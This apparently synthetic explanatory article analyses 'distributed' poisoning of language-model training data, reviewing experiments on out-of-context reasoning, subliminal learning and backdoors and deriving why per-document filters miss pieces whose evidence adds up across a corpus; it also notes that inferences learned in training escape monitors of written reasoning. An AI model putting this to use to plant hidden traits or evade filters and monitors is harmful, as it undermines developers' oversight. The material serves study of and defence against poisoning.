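# Distributed data poisoning: planting a trait in a language model through documents that each look harmless

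## What is a distributed poison?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone inserts material into a machine-learning model's training data to change how the finished model behaves. In a distributed poison, the purpose shows only in the whole set of inserted documents, never in any one of them. Such an attack would rely on the ability of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to combine weak clues from many training documents into a fact that none of them contains. If an attacker could choose that fact, it could be about the model itself, such as what sort of character it has or whom it favours. A reviewer who checked the documents one at a time would then find nothing to remove.

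### Training, poisoning and backdoors

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of its training. Developers collect billions or trillions of tokens of general text, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights so that the model gives more probability to each token that actually comes next. They do this by minimising −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over every token xᵢ of every document. Every document influences the same weights, and the sum has no term for who wrote a document or why.

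Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Bad data can enter at either stage. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in their research agenda, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, that every stage of training relies on partly untrusted sources, either the internet or crowdsourced workers.

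The textbook example of a poison comes from image recognition. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which an attacker put digital stickers on pictures of stop signs in the training set to make the network misclassify images in specific ways. A network poisoned like this behaves normally on clean pictures and makes mistakes when the sticker is present. The sticker is called a trigger, and behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger is called a backdoor. In a language model, the trigger might be an odd string of letters in the prompt, and the behaviour might be writing insecure code or an insult. A poison doesn't need a trigger if the attacker wants the model to behave differently all the time.

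In ordinary data poisoning, each poisoned document shows the bad behaviour, such as the trigger followed by the unwanted output. These documents can be a tiny fraction of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and found that 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree. But because each document shows the bad behaviour, a developer who finds one knows what the others look like.

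Attackers have long tried to make their samples less conspicuous. Fendley and colleagues describe "clean label" attacks, in which a human checker would agree with the label on every altered sample. They also distinguish input stealthiness (how well the poisoned data escapes notice) from model stealthiness (how well the poisoned model escapes notice). A distributed poison takes input stealthiness to its limit. Its documents, called pieces, need not contain a trigger or a bad output, and each may even be true. The pieces share a latent fact, which is a fact or rule that explains all of them but that none of them states.

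Such a poison would depend on out-of-context reasoning, which means using information seen only in training, not in the prompt, to answer a new question. This reasoning is inductive when the model has to infer a latent fact from many training documents and later uses it without seeing them again. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) introduced the term "inductive out-of-context reasoning". In one of its experiments, a model trained only on distances from "City 50337" to known cities could afterwards identify the city as Paris. The code name is a shared label, a name or format that marks several pieces as being about the same thing.

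### The attacker and the defender

The attacker can add text to a training set but cannot change the training process. Fendley and colleagues call this data poisoning and distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls how training runs and gives the victim a finished model. A data poisoner does not choose the loss, the order of the documents or the other material in the corpus. The poisoned text also has to get past any filters the developer applies.

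An attacker needs few resources to poison training data. Anwar and colleagues cite work on image models in which 60 dollars' worth of edits to public web content was enough to poison a web-scale training set. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden tampering with AI systems, describes a 2025 case involving a language model. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the developers of DeepSeek R1 used for training, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. The attacker in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) instead poisons a laboratory's fine-tuning data to steer the model's sentiment towards a chosen target.

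Experiments often give the attacker more than this. Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive (Anwar and colleagues put the smallest model of the Llama 2 family at roughly 300,000 dollars of computing time), so researchers commonly fine-tune an existing model, and the fine-tuning set may contain little besides the clues. A real attacker's documents would be mixed in with far more text from other people. Success under these easier conditions therefore shows that the inference is possible, but doesn't show that the attack is practical.

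The defender is whoever trains the model, and can act before, during or after training. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts published defences by these stages. Before training, developers can look for suspicious samples and delete them. During training, they can select samples that seem reliable or limit the effect of poisoned ones. After training, they can test the model for signs of poisoning, watch for inputs that trigger a backdoor, or train the model back towards benign behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne would add real-time monitoring of the model in use and auditable records of where training data came from, which make it easier to trace a fault to its source. They also call for tighter security around the developer's own systems, which is a sensible defence against intruders but does little about someone who publishes text and waits for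 a web crawler to collect it.

Spreading a trait over many documents helps the attacker most before training, because a filter that scores documents one at a time finds none that looks harmful. It helps less once the model is trained, because a preference that shows in the model's answers will also show in tests of those answers, however it was planted. Banerjee and Aarne rate systematic political bias as the least worrying kind of subversion because standard evaluations catch it fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find, since the tester does not know the trigger and, as Anwar and colleagues note, the space of possible prompts is too large for the trigger searches that researchers developed on image classifiers. They also report a finding by Hubinger and colleagues that standard safety fine-tuning mostly fails to remove a backdoor. The developer may then want to delete the responsible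 documents and train again, but those documents are hard to find because each one looks harmless.

### Three mechanisms that are easy to confuse

Several lines of research show models learning something that no training document displays. The signal reaches the model in a different way in each case, though people tend to discuss them together under headings such as "hidden signals".

Inductive out-of-context reasoning depends on what the training documents mean. The distances to City 50337 are evidence about where the city lies, and they would be the same evidence for a geographer with a map. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the ability as inferring common patterns from a set of observations in the training data. Rewording a clue preserves the evidence as long as the new version implies the same thing. Treutlein and colleagues generated many paraphrases of each document so that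 the model would not overfit to one template.

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through model-written text whose meaning is unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining replies and ask it for its favourite animal, and it sometimes names the cat. No human reader, even an expert, could infer anything about cats from the numbers, however many they saw.

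Researchers dispute why this happens. The original theoretical account relied on teacher and student starting from the same weights, so that imitating the teacher's output on any subject makes the student more like the teacher in general. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one set-up, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from a baseline of 8.9% to 50.4% when training and testing used the same system prompt, but only to 12.9% when the system prompt was empty at test time.

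Later evidence suggests that transfer is less fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) biases the teacher with a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour. It reports transfer even when all the student's weights are trained. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the same in a small, 160-million-parameter model. They also found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, but its strength varied widely. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students showed the target preference more strongly than any control did, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and data order, only 19% of students did, by a median of 0.8 points. Shared ancestry is therefore not strictly necessary,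 but an attacker without it would usually achieve very little transfer.

The third mechanism is gradient optimisation. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used it to make models learn a secret sequence that was absent from the corpus. They computed passages that push the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the sequence itself would. The passages are jumbles of unrelated word fragments, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated them all low quality.

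A distributed poison, as defined above, consists of clues that carry meaning, and the most direct evidence about it comes from work on inductive out-of-context reasoning. Results on subliminal learning and optimised text are useful for comparison but cannot replace that evidence, because different checks work in those cases. A fluency test catches optimised gibberish but would pass an ordinary sentence about an ordinary subject. Reading subliminal data does not reveal the trait, however much of the data is read, but the data may contain statistical traces. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The random numbers still produced 40 to 92% of the effect in one family of models and 5 to 36% in another.

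Clues with meaning are in one respect the easiest of the three to detect, because if the model can infer the latent fact from the documents, a sufficiently capable reader could in principle do so too. In practice, the reader would have to gather the right few hundred documents from perhaps billions and have some reason to ask what they imply together. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the *Winter Soldier* result that quality filters stop distributed poisons, or from subliminal learning that inspecting the data is pointless.

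The boundary is not always clear. Some experiments transfer a preference from one model to another through filtered prose rather than numbers, and Tang and colleagues observe that prose can carry a richer range of meaning. It can then be hard to tell how much of the effect is subliminal and how much comes from meaning implied in the text.

### The question that Anwar and colleagues left open

In 2024, Anwar and colleagues listed among their open questions whether out-of-context reasoning is an effective route for data poisoning and, if so, how to counter it. They suspected it might help an attacker because language models can do it, larger models do the more sophisticated kinds better, and it can change a model's behaviour drastically. For the last point they cited an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on documents that included the statement that an AI named Pangolin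 answers questions in German. When asked to play Pangolin, the model wrote in German.

If a description is enough to produce a behaviour, an attacker does not need to supply examples of it. A single sentence can describe almost any behaviour, such as failing at arithmetic on purpose or helping with fraud once the user gives a password. Anwar and colleagues asked whether someone could introduce arbitrary vulnerabilities by placing only such descriptions in the pretraining data. They did not claim that this would work, and they described poisoning of language models in general as badly under-researched.

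In 2024 they could cite no demonstration that web-style poisoning of pretraining works on language models and could only call it likely. A year later, experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that pretraining poisons work on models with up to 13 billion parameters. But those experiments concerned backdoors in general and do not answer the question about out-of-context reasoning.

A distributed poison also requires more of the model than the Pangolin case does. The Pangolin documents describe the behaviour openly, so a filter for statements about how an AI should act could find them. If the documents instead contained only facts from which a reader might gather what Pangolin is like, the model would have to infer the description from scattered clues and then behave as it implies, without being told that the description applies to itself. Either step can fail. Treutlein and colleagues found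 even the inference unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complicated latent facts, and they left open how far it would extend to more complex facts than those they tested.

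## Can a model infer a fact that no training document states?

Treutlein and colleagues designed the experiments in *Connecting the Dots* (released in June 2024 and presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that December) with censorship in mind, not poisoning. A developer might delete every passage that states a dangerous fact, such as how to make a pathogen, yet leave hints about it in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. If a model can put the hints together, deleting those passages isn't enough. An attacker who plants hints relies on the same ability, so the experiments also test the first step of a distributed poison, the inference, though they use harmless facts about cities, coins and arithmetic.

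### Training documents and test questions

Each experiment starts from a latent value z, such as the identity of City 50337. One function, φ_T, generates training documents from z, and another, φ_E, generates test questions from it:

d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)  and  Q ~ φ_E(z)

The researchers fine-tune a model on the documents and then ask it the questions, with none of the documents in the prompt. The questions take a different form from the documents, and a model can answer them well only if it has learned z. In the city task, for example, the documents give distances, while a question might be about the local food. To answer it, the model has to combine z with what it knows from pretraining, without writing out any reasoning. Some questions, which the paper calls "reflection" questions, ask for z directly.

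Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service and scored each model by the probability it gave to the correct answer. A high score can mislead because a model that guesses "Paris" for any unknown city, simply because Paris is famous, will be right about City 50337, which is Paris. The model before fine-tuning is a poor comparison because it often refuses to answer questions about a label it has never seen, which makes its score artificially low.

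For most tests they therefore used a baseline with shuffled prompts. They kept the correct answer fixed, asked the same question about other labels, and measured how often the fine-tuned model still gave that answer. If aᵢ is the correct answer for label i and qⱼ is the question about label j, the score is the average of p(aᵢ | qᵢ), and the baseline is the average of p(aᵢ | qⱼ) over randomly chosen j. A model that has learned a list of 19 possible answers, but not which answer belongs to which label, will get 1/19, or about 5%, on both. A score above the baseline shows that the model has connected a particular label to a particular fact, which an attacker would also need it to do.

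### Locations: five hidden cities

The hidden cities in the *Locations* task were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers labelled each with the word "City" and a random five-digit number. For each hidden city, they chose 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not identify it just from a nearby city. They wrote one question about the distance to each known city and one about the compass direction, each in five phrasings, which made 5,000 examples. Another 45 examples compared the hidden city with itself and with the other hidden cities, bringing the total to 5,045 per hidden city and 25,225 overall. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to every distance and rounded the result, so that the model could not match the figures to distances it had memorised in pretraining.

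They fine-tuned ten GPT-3.5 models in this way. For distant cities that were not in the training data, the models' distance estimates were off by 283 km on average. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. They also had to choose a typical dish from five, which requires working out the country first. The other four dishes came from neighbouring countries, and the models gave the right one an average probability of 57%. Distance estimates were worse for known cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one, probably because the models never had to produce such short distances in training.

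Every example and every test question came with the same system prompt, which explained that a GPS company gives each city a coded ID and that the assistant has access to the real names. This made the task easier, because the model only had to work out which real city "City 50337" referred to, without first discovering that it was an alias. An attacker who wanted the same help would have to put such an explanation in the poisoned documents, where a reviewer might wonder what it was for.

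The researchers also deliberately chose famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell London from Paris, but had trouble telling Paris from a small city in France. The clues were good enough to locate the city, but they did not overcome the model's bias toward guessing big cities. A planted fact that conflicts with a model's existing biases could fail in the same way, even if the clues are accurate.

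### Functions: learning a rule from its outputs

In *Functions*, the latent facts were 19 simple arithmetic functions, such as x + 14 or the remainder when x is divided by 2. Each had a name made of six random letters. A typical training example was a few lines of Python code that applied one function to a whole number between −99 and 98, followed by the result. About half of the 96,000 examples took this form, so each function appeared with each input about 13 times. The other half used only eight of the functions and combined them, by feeding the output of one into another or by adding and subtracting outputs. *Functions* was the only task in which the researchers trained a model on a type of question that they later used as a test, because the test was otherwise too hard for the model.

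The fine-tuned models could write a correct Python definition for most of the simple functions, though they struggled with rules that multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2. In a separate run with larger constants, the models learned functions as unusual as x + 883. This makes it less likely that they were just recognising rules whose inputs and outputs often appeared together in pretraining.

The models could also work backwards from an output to an input that would produce it, although the training examples always gave the input first. Earlier research had found a "Reversal Curse", where models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that B is A. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that their models avoided it because they already knew from pretraining how to invert simple functions. If so, the result may not extend to arbitrary facts about people or organisations.

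Performance was uneven, and the researchers could not explain why. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, which suggests they had learned that the function added a small number but not which one. The random names also affected the answers. When a name began with "py", a model sometimes replied with a piece of Python system text instead of a definition.

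Combining two latent facts was harder still. Models that had seen the functions only in plain examples beat the baseline by 6% when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting the outputs. The researchers call this a weak but statistically significant ability. It suggests that an attack is less likely to work if it requires a model to infer several facts separately and then draw a further conclusion from them together.

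A model may also apply a rule that it cannot state. In the online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, one of the researchers reported a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well the models predicted outputs for inputs outside the training range and how well they defined the functions. One model had learned to compute 1.75x and was right on 82% of such inputs, but its attempts at a definition included 2x, 3.5x and 15.72x. So if a developer asks a poisoned model what it has learned, a wrong or empty answer is weak evidence that the model has learned nothing.

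### Coins and Parity Learning: weak clues and hard puzzles

The *Coins* task replaced exact clues with noisy ones. Of its four coins, two were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails by the same amount. The favoured side came up 70% of the time in the data for half of the models and 80% for the other half. Each of the 6,000 examples reported a single flip, so a model needed well over a hundred of them to tell a 70% bias from an 80% one with any confidence.

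When the researchers asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, but those trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly. The researchers could use the strength of this preference to tell which bias a model had trained on, and they were right for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models had therefore learned the difference, even though half of them gave the wrong answer. GPT-3.5 could also say which way a coin was biased and place sensible bets on the next flip, but it could not tell a biased coin from a fair one.

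The models also exaggerated tendencies in their training data. If a coin had landed heads 80% of the time in training, they gave heads a probability above 90%. Treutlein and colleagues did not know why, but they suspected either an effect of the human-feedback training that chat models receive or an undocumented step in OpenAI's fine-tuning service. If models generally exaggerate weak tendencies, an attacker could produce a strong preference with documents that lean only slightly toward it, but the evidence for this is limited to one unexplained result about coins.

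In the logic puzzle *Parity Learning*, eight variables with random five-letter names each have the value 0 or 1. Each of the 32,000 training examples gives only whether the sum of four to six variables, with repeats allowed, is even or odd. Computer scientists have long studied this as a hard learning problem, but when asked about a single variable, GPT-3.5 gave the correct value an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use the values in new settings, such as code that prints one of two words depending on a variable's value.

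Some examples in this task reveal a variable's value by themselves. The sum of A, A, B, B and C, for instance, is odd exactly when C is 1, so that example reveals C. If the three lengths are equally common, about 6% of the examples are like this, and a model might have learned partly from them. The result does not depend on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The researchers repeated the task on Meta's openly available Llama 3 models, with twelve times as many examples, and both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions beat the baseline.

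### Mixture of Functions: no shared label

In the four tasks above, the model can use a name to tell which examples belong together. Treutlein and colleagues suspected that the models might be storing the latent fact in their representation of the name, and real-world evidence often has no such name. They designed *Mixture of Functions* to test whether models can infer the fact without one.

Each run used two functions from a list of five. Each of the 6,000 training documents used one of the two, chosen at random, and showed three inputs with their outputs. No document named its function or mentioned that there were two. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. They then had to pick the two functions from the list, and an answer counted only if it named exactly those two. They did poorly, but better than the baseline. They also beat the baseline when asked how many functions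 there were, or what the largest or smallest possible output would be for a given input.

Even here, the models had some help from a format that acted as a kind of label shared by the training documents and the test prompts. The researchers began the prompts with a passage in that format, with the outputs blanked out, because this improved the results.

This matters for distributed poisons because a label that runs through thousands of documents also gives a defender a way to find them. If the attacker leaves the label out, the model may learn much less. *Mixture of Functions* is not a clean test of this trade-off, because it removed the name and also required the model to infer a pair of functions instead of one. Either change could explain the poor results.

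### Learned during training or worked out on the spot?

A fine-tuned model might have memorised the documents and put the clues together only when someone asked a question. Treutlein and colleagues tested how plausible this was by putting the documents in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 (in-context learning). They used up to 200 documents, selected for relevance to the question, and again allowed no written reasoning. The model essentially failed on *Locations*, *Coins* and *Parity Learning*. On the two function tasks it beat the baseline but did worse than the fine-tuned models. Going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference.

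If a model can't infer the fact from 200 documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to infer it from memories of such documents while producing an answer. The researchers concluded that the models probably learn the fact during fine-tuning. One of them, Evans (2026), is more cautious in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, writing that in some cases part of the reasoning could be said to happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data.

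The comparison favours fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model could learn from as many as 32,000 relevant examples, and the researchers chose the tasks to suit fine-tuning and made no special effort to improve the prompts. In-context learning improved with GPT-4, but even the newer GPT-4o, given the *Locations* documents in its prompt, did worse than a fine-tuned model.

If a model has already learned the fact by the end of training, it can use the fact without writing down the steps that led to it, so someone who monitors its written reasoning will not see the inference. When the researchers tested in-context learning, they did not let the model reason in writing about the documents, a restriction that a defender would have no reason to impose. The failure of in-context learning therefore does not show that a model used as a reviewer would miss the pattern when given the right documents together.

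Some readers doubted that "reasoning" was the right word. One commenter on the researchers' forum post argued that the model can already represent an idea such as "x − 176" before fine-tuning, and that training only strengthens the link between the label and the idea. A reply pointed out that the models were much better at predicting more training examples than at describing the rule, so learning to predict examples does not automatically teach a model to describe the rule. An attacker would want to create this link whichever view is right. The commenter's account also suggests few limits on what an attacker could link to a label, since language models can represent combinations that never appeared in their training data, such as Gandalf as a Martian pirate.

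### From behaviour back to a description

Induction finds the rule behind many observations. Abduction is choosing the most likely explanation for an observation, as when you see a wet lawn and conclude that it has rained. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, August 2025) tested whether a model can do this when the possible explanations appeared only in its training data.

They described three fictional chatbots. Pangolin, which they borrowed from Berglund and colleagues, answers in German. Albatross says only "yes" or "no" and always picks the wrong one. Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, and checked by hand that none contained an example of the behaviour.

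In the first experiment, the researchers started a conversation with sample answers in the style of one chatbot, then asked the model what its name was and how it behaved. After one or more answers in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and Axolotl, the next most common name, less than 1% of the time. But it called itself Pangolin 49% of the time without any sample answers, so the German answers account for only part of the 84%.

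The results for the other two chatbots did not support abduction. GPT-4o was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing answers full of words that begin with vowels than after seeing no answers. GPT-4o mini did not reliably infer the right name for any of the three. GPT-4o was also better at describing Pangolin's behaviour than that of the other two. Imran and colleagues considered whether Pangolin was easier to identify because its name takes fewer tokens, but that would not explain the better descriptions.

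The second experiment put the sample answers in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o over seven rounds, on 50 answers at a time. The share of words beginning with a vowel rose from 30–40% in the first round's answers to more than 90% in the last. None of these answers mentioned Axolotl. A version already trained on the chatbot descriptions took four rounds to reach an average of 50% such words in its own answers, while a version without that training took all seven. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

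Imran and colleagues also checked whether the model recognised the behaviour as Axolotl's. It called itself Axolotl more often over the first two rounds, then less often, apart from a brief recovery in the fifth. By the sixth round it did so less than at the start. The researchers could not say whether this counted against abduction or whether the model was forgetting its earlier training. This decline makes it harder to be sure that GPT-4o learned faster because it had inferred which chatbot it was imitating.

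These descriptions, like the original Pangolin documents, describe the behaviour too openly to count as a distributed poison. But the second experiment suggests that an attacker could use two sets of documents, with descriptions in one helping the model learn behaviour faster from the other. Imran and colleagues also point out that a model normally needs a keyword, such as a chatbot's name, to apply a fact from training by deduction. With abduction, a situation that resembles the description may be enough. More prompts could then bring out a planted trait, but the evidence so far is a clear result for only one chatbot in one model.

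### What has changed since 2024

Treutlein and colleagues wrote that "current models are unlikely to exhibit this ability in safety-relevant contexts", because the reasoning needed there would be far harder than in their tasks. Their results varied a lot between runs and with the wording of the questions, especially for complicated facts. Their datasets consisted entirely of clues, and they thought that the irrelevant documents in a real training set could make the inference harder, though the greater variety of documents might help. In the forum post, they added that nearly every task they tried had worked once they adjusted the difficulty, but that they had picked tasks on which they expected success. They expected the ability to improve with model size, since GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which they tested both.

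Later experiments have used more natural clues. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes 20 models trained to play the word-guessing game Taboo, each with its own secret word. The training conversations contained only hints, such as the word's origin or associations. The simulated player never guessed correctly, so the word never appeared. To produce sensible hints, each model had to infer its word from ordinary language, without tables of numbers or a code name.

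A model can also infer unstated facts about itself. Evans describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to make risky financial choices, using data that never mentioned risk. The model then described itself as "risk-loving". *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes other work by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained on examples of insecure code said that the code it wrote was insecure, and a model trained to give 19th-century bird names then behaved in general as if it came from the 19th century. These inferences are closer to what an attacker would want than an inference about a city's identity, because they concern the model's own character and, in the bird-name experiment, changed how the model behaved.

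Newer models are also better at a related skill, combining two facts they already know without writing down the steps. Evans gives the example of naming the writer who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-step questions correctly, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4, which makes a judgement based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seem dated. But those questions used facts from pretraining, and Redwood Research also cites earlier findings that models are much worse at combining made-up facts introduced by fine-tuning. This fits the weak results for combined functions in *Connecting the Dots*.

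The inferences are also unreliable. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports tests in which models learned relations such as a < b and b < c in training and then had to judge whether a < c. The models mostly did better than chance but did not reason consistently.

Some of the conclusions that models draw are false. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that correct inferences from new facts and hallucinated ones come from the same process, in which the model associates concepts that appear together in training, whether or not they are related. In experiments on five language models, they found that this process produced both kinds of result. An attacker therefore can't count on a model drawing the intended conclusion from the clues. But the clues may not need to support the conclusion logically, as long as they lead the model to associate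 the right concepts.

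## How can many documents reveal together what each one hides?

A clue too weak to notice in one document can still matter, because evidence from separate documents adds up. The calculations below use standard statistics and assume an ideal statistician who extracts all the information in the documents, which a language model does not do. They illustrate how much information a distributed poison can carry and how little of it checking documents one at a time can detect, but they don't predict what a model will learn.

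### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose that a document x comes from one of two sources. Source P produces pieces of a poison, and source Q produces ordinary documents. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that each source would produce x, the log-likelihood ratio of the document is

ℓ(x) = ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The log-likelihood ratio is positive if x is more typical of P, negative if it is more typical of Q, and close to zero if it is about equally typical of both. With natural logarithms, the evidence is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

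Now take n documents that all come from the same source. If they are independent once the source is fixed, the probability of the whole set is the product of the separate probabilities, so the logarithms add:

ln [P(x₁, …, xₙ) / Q(x₁, …, xₙ)] = ℓ(x₁) + ℓ(x₂) + … + ℓ(xₙ)

Codebreakers used this rule in the Second World War. Turing illustrates it in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper typeset from the declassified manuscript, with the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. In Turing's invented figures, heart failure causes one death in five, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The man died in bed, which is 2.7 times as common among men who die of heart failure as among men who die of other causes. His father died of heart failure, which is 2.4 times as common, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which is 10 times as common. Neither of the first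 two facts would by itself make heart failure more likely than not, but the three together multiply the odds by 64, to 16 to 1 in favour. Turing added the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying them because a cipher could involve thousands.

The average of ℓ(x) over documents from P is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), is the average evidence, in nats, that one piece drawn from source P gives for P over source Q. It is zero only if the two sources are identical. On average, n independent pieces supply n × KL(P‖Q) nats, so if the divergence is above zero, enough pieces will give any level of confidence. Ten rewordings of one clue are not independent, so they give an ideal statistician no more evidence than the clue itself, although they may help a language model to learn it.

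### The limit on checking one document

A filter that judges each document alone flags some set of possible documents, A. Its true positive rate is P(A), its false positive rate is Q(A), and the difference between them is its advantage over flagging at random. Two inequalities limit this advantage:

P(A) − Q(A) ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the two probabilities for any set A. The first inequality means that the rates of missed pieces and false alarms must add up to at least 1 − TV, as Cai and Wu (2012) state in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*. The best filter flags a document whenever P(x) is at least as large as Q(x). The second inequality is Pinsker's, which *On f-Divergences* (2018) gives in a general form.

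The limit applies to human readers as well as classifiers. A real filter will usually do worse, since its designer does not know P. If the divergence is 0.0002 nats per document, no filter can have an advantage of more than one percentage point on a single document. Yet 50,000 independent documents would supply 10 nats of evidence on average, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1.

Clues that are equally hard to detect can provide very different amounts of evidence. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary documents and 2 of every 1,000 poisoned documents. A filter that flags the word has an advantage of 0.001, the difference between the two rates. If the rates were 500 and 501 per 1,000, the advantage would be the same, but each document would provide nearly 200 times less evidence. *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019) shows, using coins, that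 Pinsker's inequality can greatly understate the divergence when the probabilities are small.

How much a piece differs from an ordinary document is separate from how much evidence it gives about the latent fact. A sentence about the distance to "City 50337" looks odd, so a filter could flag it easily, but one distance says little about which city it is. Identifying the city requires comparing the distances expected for Paris with those expected for other cities, such as London. A distributed poison has to make each piece look like an ordinary document while still including enough evidence across the pieces to identify the latent fact.

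### Seventy per cent or eighty?

In the coin task from *Connecting the Dots*, a coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Someone who has to say which after seeing one flip does best by answering "80%" after heads and "70%" after tails. This rule answers "80%" for 80% of flips of the 80% coin and 70% of flips of the 70% coin, so its advantage is 0.1. If the two coins are equally likely, the rule is right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

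The evidence in one flip is just as slight. If the true bias is 0.7, the average is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.028 nats

If the true bias is 0.8, the average is about 0.026 nats. Pinsker's inequality then caps the advantage at about 0.11, close to the true limit of 0.1.

An appendix to *Connecting the Dots* calculates how many flips an ideal statistician needs to tell whether a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or 0.8. The statistician starts by treating the two as equally likely, counts the heads and chooses 0.8 if the count reaches a threshold. Keeping the average error below 10% takes at least 122 flips, and keeping it below 5% takes 200. In 122 flips, the 0.7 coin lands heads about 85 times on average and the 0.8 coin about 98 times, so the best threshold is about 92.

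When the true bias is 0.7, those 122 flips give about 3.4 nats of evidence on average, or odds of 31 to 1. The average has to be well above the 9 to 1 that corresponds to 90% confidence because the total varies by chance. Its standard deviation is 2.7 nats, so roughly one set of flips in ten still favors the wrong coin.

The models in the experiment had far more evidence than this. Their training data contained 1,500 flips of each coin, enough to give an ideal statistician about 42 nats of evidence and near-certainty about each coin's bias. Yet, as the previous section described, the models exaggerated both biases, treating a 70% chance as about 82% and an 80% chance as about 97%.

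When the models gave the wrong bias, they may have learned the wrong probabilities and reported them correctly. To test this, the researchers rescored the answers against the learned probabilities. Scores on multiple-choice questions did not change. On questions that asked for a number, GPT-3.5 did worse and GPT-4 did better, so the test did not settle whether the error arose in learning or in reporting.

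### What dilution does to the evidence

In the coin calculation, the statistician knows that every flip comes from the same coin, but in a real training set the pieces are mixed with other people's documents and the statistician doesn't know which they are. Suppose that a share ε of the N documents are pieces. A document drawn at random then follows the mixture M = (1 − ε)Q + εP, and the statistician has to decide whether the corpus follows M or Q.

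If r(x) = P(x)/Q(x), the likelihood ratio of one document is now 1 + ε(r(x) − 1), which is close to 1 when ε is small. The average evidence per document is

KL(M‖Q) ≈ ½ ε² χ²(P‖Q), where χ²(P‖Q) is the average of (r(x) − 1)² over ordinary documents

The evidence falls with the square of ε because r(x) averages exactly 1 over ordinary documents, which cancels the terms proportional to ε. The lecture note *Local behavior of divergence* gives the full proof.

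The total evidence across the corpus is about ½Nε²χ². If the attacker inserts a fixed number of documents, k, then ε = k/N and the total is k²χ²/(2N). Adding ordinary text until the corpus is ten times larger therefore cuts the total evidence to a tenth. The total stays constant only if k grows in proportion to the square root of N.

Suppose we mix 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time with flips of an ordinary coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The 1,000 flips add about 100 extra heads however many ordinary flips there are, but the random variation in the total grows as we add more ordinary flips.

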